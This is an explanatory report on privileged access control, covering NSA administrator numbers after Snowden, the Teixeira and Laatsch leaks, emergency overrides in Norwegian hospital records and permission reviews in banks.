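A purge changes how many people hold a permission on one day. It does not change how many new people receive the permission each month or how many lose it. If an organisation makes g new grants a month, and a fraction d of holders lose the permission each month, the number of holders settles at

N = g / d.

Suppose an agency grants administrator rights to 30 people a month, and 2% of holders lose them each month because they leave or change jobs. The number of administrators settles at 30 / 0.02 = 1,500. A purge cuts it to 1,000. The next month, 20 people lose their rights and 30 gain them, so the number immediately starts to rise. It reaches about 1,110 after a year and 1,260 after three years, with no change in policy and no carelessness. If regular reviews doubled the monthly removal rate to 4%, or if the agency halved new grants, the number would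 settle at 750.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General recommended that everyone who approved requests follow a consistent process based on mission needs, and that the NSA periodically compare its number of privileged users and data transfer agents with the number its work required. The NSA agreed, but the auditors noted that it had not specified any action to make approvers consistent, and they asked for a further response.

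### The NSA's reply

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, wrote that the agency had made extensive progress in a short time, improving its security while continuing intelligence work across a very complex network. He called the result "a good news story". He argued that mission requirements "shift daily as a result of world events", so system administrators must keep changing their priorities too.

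Smithberger also pointed to policy made outside the agency. The move from "need to know" towards "need to share", and a new computing environment for all the intelligence agencies, had changed the way much of the NSA's technology had to work. The NSA was doing most of the technical work for that environment. A large migration requires people who can reconfigure systems, so it is plausible that administrator numbers rose partly because the government had asked for wider sharing. The NSA gave no figures for this effect.

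Smithberger wrote that no single measure could eliminate insider threats and that several layers of defence had reduced them significantly. This is a fair objection to judging the whole campaign by the number of administrators, because an agency with more of them could still be safer if each had narrower rights, logged in with a token and worked under monitoring. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some risks and that nobody could remove them all. But they had found some of the layers incomplete, including monitoring and two-stage authentication.

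The NSA also objected to the auditors' statement that it was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". It asked them to call its approach tactical or reactionary instead, because of the urgency after the leak. The auditors agreed that the approach had been both tactical and reactionary, but they kept the sentence.

### Real need or poor management

The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. Working groups had chosen the initiatives in undocumented discussions and had not agreed how to tell when one was complete. In some cases staff wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring it finished. The NSA did not formally assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years into the campaign.

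Much of this is plainly poor management. An agency that loses its list of privileged users cannot control their number, whatever its missions require. Changing missions also don't explain the unlocked server racks, since an administrator can lock a rack in a few seconds.

The growth in numbers is harder to interpret. After the 2013 re-applications, at least some of the people on the list had asked for their access in writing and given a reason, so the increase that followed was unlikely to consist only of forgotten permissions from old jobs. It suggests that people wanted these rights for current work. The requests are weaker evidence that people needed them, because an email is easy to write and an approver who refuses one will hear from the team whose system stays broken.

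The auditors did not ask how often privileged users exercised their access rights, or what would have gone wrong without them. The House Intelligence Committee expected the government eventually to spend billions of dollars repairing the damage Snowden did. Suppose, with invented odds, that a privileged user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a leak that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000 per user per year. If each request for temporary access wastes $50 of time, standing access is worth granting only to someone who needs it more than 2,000 times a year, or about eight times every working day. A full-time administrator may well need it that often, but an engineer who repairs one system twice a month would need it far less.

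The NSA had two chances to find out which of its staff needed privileged access. In the summer of 2013 it took rights away from a whole group, and a record of what stopped working would have shown directly which rights the work required. Monitoring software for all privileged users would also have shown which rights people used, but that was one of the initiatives the agency did not finish. The case is therefore only weak evidence that the NSA's work required so many privileged users, though it is good evidence that access grows back when an organisation does not control new grants.

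### After the audit

In the month the auditors finished, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of NSA hacking tools. Prosecutors also charged Harold Martin, a contractor, with taking home 50 terabytes of data from the NSA and other agencies. Savage (2017), in *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*, cited both events as signs of how serious the audit's warnings were. Neither event shows that the growth in privileged users caused a loss.

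In August 2016 the NSA also put all its networks under one directorate. Until then, its chief information officer had set security policy for all its computers but directly managed only some of them, and other directorates had run the rest. NSA officials explained this in their reply to a second audit, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017). Censors removed most of that audit's findings, but the reply by the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, remains partly readable. Rogers accepted that the agency had lacked a prioritised strategy and sufficient internal controls, and had been unable to carry out its plans fully.

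The reply also stated that the NSA now had a different goal for administrators, which was to ensure that none of them could act "without being observed" or cover their tracks. That goal does not limit the number of administrators or their access. It depends on complete monitoring, which the agency did not yet have. The auditors recommended that it identify every desktop computer on its network and work out how to monitor those it was not yet monitoring. In September 2017 the NSA began sending weekly automatic notices about computers that did not comply. It expected to finish its main improvements between April and June 2018.

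In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general published an unclassified overview of its audits for the first time. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms was still not working properly. MeriTalk reported that the overview also found the agency "had no authoritative system inventory". The inspector general considered this a fundamental deficiency because it made the NSA's security harder to assess. It was also a form of the 2013 problem, since an agency without a full list of its systems cannot list everyone who has rights over them. The NSA (2018) said that its management agreed with all the recommendations.

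A year later, and six years after Alexander introduced the two-person rule, the inspector general again found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls, as Defense One (2019) reported. Staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses, and many of the agency's system security plans were inaccurate or incomplete.

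## The Teixeira leak and administrators who can read what they maintain

After the Snowden leak, the NSA tried to reduce the number of its privileged users. Ten years later, a leak from an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts raised the question of how much the people who maintain a secret network need to read. Jack Teixeira, a junior IT specialist, had an account on a top secret network so he could help maintain it. He used it to read intelligence, which he then posted on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

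### What the job required

The main account of how this happened is the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). Teixeira received his top secret clearance in June 2021. His squadron maintained computers for the intelligence units at Otis Air National Guard Base, and this work gave him access to JWICS, a top secret network that holds intelligence reports. The FBI believes he began posting classified material as early as February 2022. At first he posted rewritten paragraphs. Around January 2023, he began taking documents home and photographing them because he was afraid of being caught transcribing at work.

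Teixeira worked nights in a crew of three. When no intelligence mission was running, the crew had the building to themselves, and their main duties were making sure the heating and air conditioning worked and answering the phones. They sometimes did preventive maintenance, which could leave one person alone for hours.

The Air Force Inspector General concluded that IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but "do not require access to intelligence content or products". For Teixeira's job, this seems clearly right. A technician can replace a faulty cable or install an update without opening any intelligence reports.

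Teixeira also didn't need administrator rights to read intelligence websites on JWICS, which his colleagues saw him doing much as an analyst would. Snowden, by contrast, had used administrator rights to search other people's personal drives. Teixeira's case is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of administrator rights, and better evidence that organisations give maintenance staff an ordinary reader's access without asking whether they need it.

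### How an account came to count as need to know

Some people in the unit believed that a clearance and a JWICS account allowed them to read anything they could find on the network. The rules did not permit this, but users had little reason to suspect they were wrong, since any page that opened for everyone appeared to be allowed.

The official definition of need to know made the mistake easier. It leaves whoever holds the information to decide who needs it, which works when one officer hands another a paper file, but no holder is present when a technician opens a web page. The Air Force Inspector General called the definition "insufficient" for digital information and noted that some newer rules also forbid people to acquire material their duties don't require. But those rules rely on self-restraint, so they do little to stop a reader who is willing to break them.

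Inspectors who visited the base in May 2023 found that members also treated a person's presence on the operations floor as proof of both clearance and need to know (Air Force Inspector General, *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA*, 2023). Many had worked together for years and trusted one another. The IT desk was on the same open floor as the intelligence teams, with no permanent barrier between them, so support staff could see other people's screens. Another group in the same wing had more physical barriers.

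Some restricted sites on the classified networks also required a digital certificate. An agent outside the base issued the certificates without confirming with the unit that the recipient needed one, and nobody at the base could manage them when people changed jobs. Unit members told the Air Force Inspector General that some colleagues held certificates they didn't need. They asked for a visible sign of each person's current access requirements so that they could challenge one another.

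The squadron's leaders added to the confusion by encouraging IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings. Support staff felt cut off from the intelligence work, and the briefings, part of a programme called "know your why", were meant to show them why the network mattered. The Air Force Inspector General found that the briefings contained more highly classified information than this purpose required and made it harder to question anyone's need to know. A supervisor who has invited a technician to hear top secret intelligence can't easily object when the technician looks up more of it.

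Broad access therefore gave the Air Force very little in this case beyond somewhat better morale and not having to decide who should see what. Wing leaders had focused on processing clearances and granting access, which the intelligence mission needed immediately, and had given the rest of the security programme too little support.

### Four warnings

Colleagues noticed Teixeira's reading four times in about six months:

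- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on top secret websites and told his supervisor, who made no written record.
- On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. Supervisors told him to shred the note and to stop research for which he had no need to know. Nobody checked what the note contained or whether he had destroyed it.
- On 25 October, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be top secret information. Supervisors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
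- On 30 January 2023, a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence. Security officials then received a much reduced version of the concerns, without the written records of the earlier incidents.

Teixeira kept his access until the FBI arrested him, almost seven months after the sticky note incident. The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in his unit had intentionally failed to report what they knew, and that a proper report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. Some feared that security officials would "overreact".

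That fear suggests a practical drawback of combining maintenance and reading in one account. If the squadron had reported Teixeira, security officials would probably have restricted his access to the systems or the building, and the squadron would have lost a technician. If his supervisor could have blocked only his access to the intelligence sites, reporting him would have disrupted the squadron much less. Discipline was also slow because Teixeira was on federal orders, which required the squadron to consult an office at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Supervisors in the wing sometimes wrote informal memos to avoid that process.

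The unit also had no permission controls on print jobs and no rules for printed documents, so anyone on the night shift could print in volume without detection. Members later suggested limiting which accounts could print and having two people track each printed document. Either measure would have barely affected maintenance work.

### Separating maintenance from reading

The simplest technique is to give an administrator two accounts. One is for email and other ordinary work. The other can restart servers, install updates and change settings, but cannot open the document sites. If neither of Teixeira's accounts had worked on the intelligence sites, he could have done his job without being able to browse them. A different team has to control the list of who may read what, because an administrator whose maintenance account can edit that list can add their own name.

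Encryption goes further by letting administrators maintain files they cannot read. The system encrypts each document, and a separate key server, run by other people, holds the keys. When an analyst opens a report, the key server checks the analyst's permissions and releases the key for that report alone. A storage administrator can still copy, move, back up or delete the file without the key. Much of Snowden's official work consisted of moving files in bulk, which doesn't require reading them.

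Encryption alone would not have stopped Teixeira. If the key server had released keys to anyone with a JWICS account, it would have released them to him. Somebody still has to decide which readers need which documents, and the unit at Otis had mostly not done that.

Supervised sessions suit work in which the administrator must see some content. The administrator connects through a gateway that opens only for the length of an approved job and records the screen, while a second person watches and can end the session. The administrator can still read whatever appears during the job.

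### Work that resists separation

Technicians are more likely to need to read files when they diagnose faults than when they do routine maintenance. Suppose an analyst complains that one report appears as a blank page. A technician can check the network, the storage and the analyst's permissions without seeing the text. If those all work, the fault may lie in the report itself, and a harmless test document will not reproduce it. The technician then has to open the report or ask the analyst to sit through the repair.

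Search creates a similar problem. To let analysts search a million reports, a program has to read every one and build an index of the words. Anyone with full control of the machine it runs on could reach the text of the whole collection. The same applies to software that scans documents for viruses or translates them. An administrator could also alter the program that displays reports to secretly save a copy each time an authorised reader opens one. Processors that keep a program's memory encrypted make this more difficult, but someone still has to install and update the program.

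Even so, separation makes an administrator's access harder to abuse. Teixeira only had to open a web page, whereas altering a server takes more skill, leaves evidence and is hard to explain as curiosity. Separation therefore works better against opportunists than against determined experts.

Recovery after a failure is the hardest case. Administrators can restore encrypted files from a backup without reading them, and an analyst can check a sample. But if the key server fails and its keys are lost, nobody can read the files again. Organisations therefore keep a spare master key, and whoever holds it can read every file.

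One solution is to split the master key among several people. With a standard mathematical method, an organisation can give shares to five officers so that any two can rebuild the key and one alone learns nothing. Suppose, with invented odds, that each officer has a 70% chance of answering the phone at night, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the five answer is

1 − 0.3^5 − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 ≈ 97%.

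This is much better than the 70% chance of reaching a single key holder, and no officer can use the key alone. But the repair has to wait on about one night in 33.

### What separation costs

The cost of supervision depends mainly on how many jobs expose content. Let n be the number of maintenance jobs a week, t the time each takes, and s the share that need a second person. The extra staff time is

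n × t × s.

In a hypothetical unit, 20 technicians each do 30 jobs a week and each job takes 20 minutes, which makes 600 jobs and 200 hours of work. Supervising every job would take another 200 hours, or five full-time staff. If only 5% of the jobs expose content, supervising just those takes 10 hours, or a quarter of one person's week. A unit that sorts its jobs first can therefore require supervision where content is exposed without adding several staff.

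If an outage keeps 200 analysts from working while a technician waits half an hour for a supervisor, the unit loses 100 hours, as much time as routine supervision takes in ten weeks. During outages, it may be better to let the technician start alone in a recorded session and have someone review the recording afterwards.

Small units also have fewer people to share the work. A base with a night crew of three can hardly staff a separate key team and would have to rely on one elsewhere. But the crew at Otis could have done its inspections in pairs while the third person answered the phones. This would have slowed the inspections but required no extra staff on the shift.

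These costs are a reason to allow exceptions for particular jobs. They don't justify letting every technician read everything.

### The reforms of 2023

When the Air Force published the inspector general's findings in December 2023, it announced that it had disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, and removed the wing's commander. Defense One's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) listed the reforms, including better enforcement of need to know for electronic and paper documents, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, more guidance on physical security, and better training. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was pursuing zero-trust network design and continuous vetting of cleared staff.

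Only the first reform Defense One listed deals directly with what an IT account can open. None of the reforms comes with a measure of success, such as the number of maintenance accounts that can still reach intelligence sites. The NSA's missing counts after the Snowden leak show why such measures matter. Better reporting would have helped in Teixeira's case, but it works only after someone has begun to read.

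Later prosecutions give some idea of how far other agencies separated IT work from intelligence. None of the people charged worked for the Air Force, so the cases don't show whether its reforms worked. They also don't show how common the problem is, because technicians who never misuse their access aren't prosecuted.

### Laatsch and the people who run the monitoring

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. The FBI arrested him in May 2025. His duties included "enabling user activity monitoring on individuals with access to DIA systems", according to the FBI affidavit quoted by the security company Bastille (2025). Some of those individuals were under investigation and were not supposed to know it (Anderson,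 2025, *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made*). He also helped outside partners, such as the police, use insider threat tools.

None of these duties obviously requires a collection of finished intelligence reports. Someone who runs monitoring software may have to see a document that a suspect opened, so Laatsch plausibly needed some content. But ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported that he offered a foreign government completed intelligence products and some unprocessed intelligence, and that he said he had access to several repositories of classified information. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to one count of distributing national defence information. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he would be sentenced in January 2027.

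Laatsch copied documents by hand at his workstation and carried the notes out in his socks and lunch box. He wrote that many of them took him 40 to 60 minutes each, so the nine documents in his first delivery would have taken roughly six to nine hours to copy. The limits on volume and removable media that could have stopped Manning would have done little here. Only restricting which documents he could open would have prevented the copying.

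His job also let him watch for an investigation of himself. Law&Crime reported that he claimed "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity" in his first email. He later said that colleagues could not easily open a case on him in secret, because they would first have to change his permissions and he would notice. ClearanceJobs reported that the investigation began because the foreign government he had approached told the United States. The FBI then posed as that government, and DIA cameras recorded him taking notes.

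An agency can avoid this weakness by giving each monitoring technician access only to the cases assigned to them. Technicians would then be unable to see a new investigation by default, and the agency could open one without changing anyone's permissions. Cases against the monitoring staff could go to a separate team.

### Later cases and the value of logs

In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a contractor's systems administrator in Maryland, with unlawfully keeping national defence information. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), the FBI alleged that he began opening intelligence reports about a foreign country in October 2025, took screenshots, printed documents and cut off their classification markings. According to the affidavit, he "had no need to know", as the inspector general had also found of IT staff at Otis. A later indictment accused him of sending photographs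 of classified documents to a reporter. The Justice Department said his access to compartmented intelligence lasted only while it was essential to his job. If the allegations are true, that condition did not stop him from opening the reports.

Monitoring worked better here than in Teixeira's case, because the employer in this case detected the activity. Still, more than ten weeks passed between the first alleged access and the arrest. Part of that time may have gone into surveillance to gather evidence.

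In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, who developed software to connect systems for a CIA contractor. *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (Justice Department, 2026) quotes an assistant attorney general as saying that Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties". *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that investigators compared the people who had opened five CIA reports with those who had visited a journalist's newsletter. Six people had visited the newsletter, but only Brinksman had allegedly read all five reports and the five articles based on them. The charge is unproven, and a civil liberties group has called it an attack on press freedom.

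The access logs in that case narrowed a large organisation to one suspect, but the articles had appeared over a period of nearly seven months before the arrest. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), Abraham Lemma, a former IT contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department itself and the agency that runs US spy satellites, pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia.

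## Emergency override in hospital records

Doctors and nurses have to read patients' records to do their jobs, whereas a technician can maintain a secret network without reading the intelligence on it. A hospital often can't predict whose records they will need, because a patient may arrive unconscious or move between wards as the diagnosis changes. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that such work is hard to fit into strict rules, and that in a crisis access to information matters more than privacy. Most electronic record systems therefore limit access but let clinicians override the limits if they give a reason. Much of the evidence on how this works comes from Norway.

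### How the software decides

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to Norwegian hospital records, describes the system sold by the country's largest supplier. A nurse's role determines which kinds of document they can open, and their workplace determines which wards' documents. When the nurse tries to open a record, the software also checks for a current link between the patient and the ward, such as an admission, an appointment or a referral, and opens the record at once if it finds one.

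If it finds none, the nurse may have two kinds of override. A routine override is for legitimate work that the rules don't cover, such as answering a call from a patient's relative, and the nurse picks a reason from a list. An emergency override requires a typed explanation and usually opens all the patient's medical data, though a hospital can hold back some psychiatric notes. The system logs the two kinds separately.

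*Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) shows a typical warning screen, where users read that they are about to "override patient security" and enter a name, a password and a reason. One of the paper's Belgian examples involves an override outside a medical emergency. A family doctor who works a shift at an out-of-hours centre loses access to its records when the shift ends. He then needs an override to open a report he wrote if he wants to discuss the patient with the patient's own doctor the next day.

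### How often Norwegian staff used overrides

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for what appears to be the same study. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by override, and about 45% of users had done so. The review also mentions 12,298 staff, but it is unclear whether that includes all users or only those who used an override.

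Hystad took related figures from Røstad's thesis for one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Routine overrides accounted for 17% of all record views. The thesis lists 54,096 routine overrides and 67 emergency overrides. The 54,096 figure is probably a count of patient records rather than separate overrides, because it is about half of 100,000. The true number of overrides may therefore be higher.

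Clinicians used the routine override in one record view out of six. Some may have faced a real emergency, but emergencies can explain very little of this use. Most overrides must have come from ordinary work that the rules did not fit, or from curiosity. Røstad and Edsberg thought that the more informative reasons clinicians gave showed what the normal rules ought to allow, and that better logs could help hospitals reduce the need for overrides.

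Overrides take up little of clinicians' time. At ten seconds each, 54,096 overrides a month would take 150 hours, or about one full-time job across eight hospitals. Most of the work falls to whoever has to check afterwards that the reasons clinicians gave were true.

### Why nobody can check the log by hand

Røstad and Edsberg judged that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were uninformative. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010, according to Hystad. An earlier project there had found that routine overrides accounted for about 15% of opened documents. If the same share applied to lookups, there would be 150,000 overrides a month to review. At two minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time staff. Two minutes is optimistic, since a reviewer may have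 to find out whether a relative really called.

The reasons staff select for overrides are poor evidence. In the Rikshospitalet project, a third of the staff who used overrides most often did not choose deliberately from the list of reasons. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half found the step annoying and the rest said you get used to it. Users of AI agents get used to approving permission prompts in much the same way.

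Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) tested record systems at four large hospital trusts in 2014 for its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. All the systems accepted any word or character as a reason for access, and staff complained that the listed reasons did not match their work. All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none systematically checked for snooping on its own initiative. Riksrevisjonen concluded that a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

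Software can reduce the number of lookups that a hospital has to review. Hystad described a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, finished in 2012, that scored about 7.3 million lookups against eight suspicious patterns. Only 150 scored especially high, and the hospital's managers followed up 29 of them. That is easily few enough to investigate, but nobody knows how many improper lookups fitted none of the patterns. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes software that instead tries to explain each lookup. A patient could then read the list of everyone who had opened the record and report any access that looked suspicious.

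### Access tied to a decision about care

Since 2001, Norway's national standard for patient records has called for a closer link between access and treatment, known as decision-based access. In the standard's example, quoted by Hystad, a surgeon decides that a patient should come back a year after an operation, and records the decision along with the information the check-up will require. A year later, a different doctor opens the record by selecting that check-up. The decision gives access to whoever has to carry it out, and the access ends when the treatment ends.

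This form of just-in-time access is clever because clinicians have to record most of these decisions anyway. It works less well when care begins before anyone has recorded a decision, or when a colleague from another ward gives informal advice.

Hospitals adopted the system slowly, and by 2014 there was almost no research on how well it worked. Hystad therefore put several rounds of questions to a panel of users and a panel of system administrators. Many of the old problems remained. The rules still did not follow treatment closely enough, so staff had to use overrides extensively to keep patients safe. These overrides produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically. Suggested improvements included more training, common settings across hospitals, access that followed treatment more closely, and simpler overrides. Simpler overrides would save clinicians time but would probably make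 the logs longer.

Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, introduced decision-based access in 2012 and soon granted wider access than it had planned. The software could not accommodate everyone's work, and users found the frequent overrides cumbersome. Access had also grown at the NSA, but the hospital could cite patient safety as well as convenience as a reason.

Norwegian hospitals gave staff both too little and too much access. In a 2008 survey by Andresen and Aasland, cited by Hystad, 26.5% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers said that a lack of access had kept them from doing a task. In a 2011 survey of 264 health workers at Oslo University Hospital, 51.9% agreed at least partly that they could read confidential information about patients they were not responsible for.

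Riksrevisjonen found that some of the excess access had little to do with unpredictable care. No trust had a routine for withdrawing permissions when staff moved to another workplace. Banks look for such leftover permissions in their periodic reviews. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's routine override opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, whether or not they were treating the patient.

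The trusts also differed widely in how much access they allowed. At St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, some physiotherapists, nutritionists and pharmacists who treated physical illness had normal access to psychiatric records. The University Hospital of North Norway gave nobody normal access across the boundary between physical and psychiatric care, and required an emergency override instead. The health minister replied that patients with several conditions require many staff to see both kinds of record. That may be true, but two university hospitals with similar work had set different rules, so necessity can't account for all of the wider access. Nobody measured whether patients in the north were worse off under the stricter rule, which would have been the best evidence of whether narrow access harms patients.

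### Open records and shared passwords

Sinclair and Smith reported that several medical institutions let every clinician who logs in see every patient's data. In the institutions' experience, the need-to-know principle was too complicated to apply, and too much restriction could lead to deaths. Sinclair and Smith gave no count of the deaths or near misses behind this judgement. A doctor on one hospital's IT committee asked the researchers whether they wanted to build better "IT security police" or to help patients.

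Even a hospital with open records needs to know who is reading them, and clinicians often get around the controls that would show this. For their 2015 study *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed clinicians and watched them work. In one of their examples, quoted in Boing Boing's *Healthcare workers prioritize helping people over information security (disaster ensues)* (2016), nurses who prepared patients for surgery had to record the minute at which each patient entered the operating room, two minutes' walk from the computer. On paper, they had written down a time two minutes ahead. The new electronic system did not accept future times, so the nurses stayed logged in, switched off the monitor, took the patient down the hall and came back to enter the time.

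Anyone who switched the monitor on in the meantime could have read records under a nurse's name. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds Healthcare Workers Frequently Circumvent Computer Security Controls* reported that clinicians in the study also shared passwords to reach the same patients' charts quickly, and that many wrote their passwords down. Riksrevisjonen found that staff had borrowed one another's logins at two of the four Norwegian trusts. A log can't identify a snooper if it records someone else's name, so a hospital that relies on audit has to make logging in fast enough that staff will log in as themselves.

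### Audit and warnings instead of limits

According to Hystad, Norwegian health organisations have argued for wide access because establishing what each user needs would take too much work, and because logs protect privacy well enough. The argument depends on how many people snoop and whether logs stop them.

In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 17.6% of respondents admitted to having read a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they could not defend. In the 2011 Oslo survey, the figure was 13.6%. Both are probably too low, since people under-report their own misconduct. In a Swedish interview study, 40 of 41 hospital staff said that colleagues had read records improperly. None of these figures measures the share of lookups that are improper, because someone who snooped once in a twenty-year career counts the same as someone who did it every week.

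Logging also has a downside for patients. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the log would show it. In Oslo, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. Logging can therefore keep a clinician from reading a record just as refusing access can, and the hospital won't know it happened.

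The best evidence for warnings comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large American academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating, and the hospital later verified that all of these were violations. On the night they were flagged, 219 of the employees received an email saying that the hospital had identified the access and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning. Four people in the warned group (2%) accessed records without authorisation again during the trial, compared with 90 (40%) in the other group.

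That is a very large effect for one email. The authors wrote that they chose the recipients at random, although the paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised. One author worked for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. The trial included only people the software had already caught, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents a first offence or how people behave when the software misses them.

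The unwarned employees committed 326 repeat offences, and 313 of these involved the same patient as the first offence. Most of these employees were apparently interested in one particular person rather than in records generally. A hospital could prevent about 96% of such repeats by blocking an employee from that patient's record after the first alert, with an emergency override, while leaving their access to other patients' records unchanged.

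A warning works only if someone notices the access. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 of its million monthly lookups at random. An employee who opens a neighbour's record ten times has about a 1% chance of having any of those lookups checked. If software flags each improper lookup with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

Flagging improper lookups requires a rough record of who is treating whom, as does limiting access in advance. If that record is out of date, a strict limit may delay a patient's treatment, while monitoring results in an unnecessary email to a clinician. A hospital can therefore use a record for monitoring that would be too unreliable for refusing access, though monitoring can't undo a disclosure.

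Patients can do some of the checking themselves. Norway's public health portal now shows them which hospital employees have opened their records, according to Helsenorge's *Patient records*. A patient will recognise the name of a former partner whom an auditor would see only as another nurse. But the patient may not know whether an unfamiliar employee had a legitimate reason to open the record, as a laboratory technician might.

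The override has changed little in principle. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 design for a health card that patients carry, still requires a justification, an automatic log entry and a later review. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a tighter version that releases only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. To do this, the software first has to infer what the emergency is, but if the patient is unconscious, the doctor may be opening the record to find that out.

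## The cost of correcting permissions in banks and cloud systems

Banks can plan access better than hospitals can, because a loan officer's work next month will probably resemble this month's. They also have a legal reason to keep permissions narrow, since auditors who apply the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on the accuracy of company accounts, report unnecessary access as a weakness. Bank staff still collect permissions they don't need, and banks have found these slow and expensive to remove. Netflix and Google have had more success on parts of their own systems, after building software to automate most of the process.

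### How bank staff collect permissions

*Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) reports on visits to US retail and investment banks, including three weeks that team members spent inside one investment bank's security group. Large investment banks had thousands of information systems and millions of different permissions. Working out which permissions a new employee would need was so complicated that departments commonly asked for the employee to be given the same ones as whichever colleague had the most.

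Excess permissions become permanent when each new employee receives a copy of the largest set in the department. Suppose a job requires 80 permissions and the person with the most has 200. Every new employee starts with 200, and if one of them gains 10 more for a project, the next starts with 210. People lose their permissions when they leave, but turnover doesn't reduce the excess because their replacements receive the largest set again.

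Staff who transfer keep leftover permissions from their old jobs, and investment bank staff transferred often. IT staff joked that they could trace a person's career from that person's permissions. They gave examples in which 50 to 90% of the people with access to a data store also had leftover access to information they no longer needed. IT staff chose these examples, so the figures don't show how common the problem was across banks.

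Some old permissions are dangerous only when combined with new ones. In an example from Sinclair and colleagues, a bank clerk who writes cheques is promoted but keeps the right to write them so that he can help at busy times. If his new job also lets him edit or delete the cheque records, he can steal money and remove the evidence. Such combinations are easy to miss partly because the bank had a sensible reason for leaving him the old permission.

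It was often unclear who should have ended the access. Many bank employees reported to several managers, each responsible for different projects. Without one manager to ask, IT departments tended to grant whatever access people requested, and they had no way to tell when someone stopped needing it.

### A review that cut too much

The investment bank was finishing a review of permissions in every application that Sarbanes-Oxley covered. Employees first gave up the permissions they knew they didn't need, and their managers then checked the rest. Employees collectively gave up 15% of their access to applications, more than staff had expected. Technologists said they "just didn't want to worry about" access they had no use for, though employees also knew their managers would check next. By the end, most employees had 30 to 50% fewer permissions.

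Many of them had also lost access they needed. Some could not match the written description of a permission to anything they did. An employee might click a green button every day without knowing that it launched a particular application. In other cases, one application had a hidden dependency on another, so giving up a permission that looked irrelevant stopped important work elsewhere. Sinclair and colleagues did not report how many people this affected or how long the repairs took.

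The bank also could not measure how much safer the review had made it, though the review satisfied the auditors. Removing twice as many permissions from Alice as from Bob does not mean that the risk from Alice's access fell twice as far, and some business units had hardly taken part.

Each employee had hundreds of permissions, and a supervisor might have to check thousands. If a supervisor has ten staff with 300 permissions each and spends ten seconds on each permission, the review takes more than eight hours, and ten seconds is too short to investigate anything unfamiliar. A bank with 2,000 such supervisors would spend about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine years of one person's work.

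The organisation also kept changing during the review. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 structural changes in a few months, or about 16 every working day if that took three months. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within weeks. The reviewers worked from a snapshot of the permissions that they updated only a few times, so some of their decisions must have been out of date before the review ended.

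### The price of defining roles

Roles should make reviews easier, because a supervisor can check that someone is a loan officer without checking 300 separate permissions. But someone has to define the roles first. At one very large retail bank, a team spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications, and the bank expected significant further work to keep them current. A team at another firm estimated that its existing applications would produce far more simple roles than the firm had employees.

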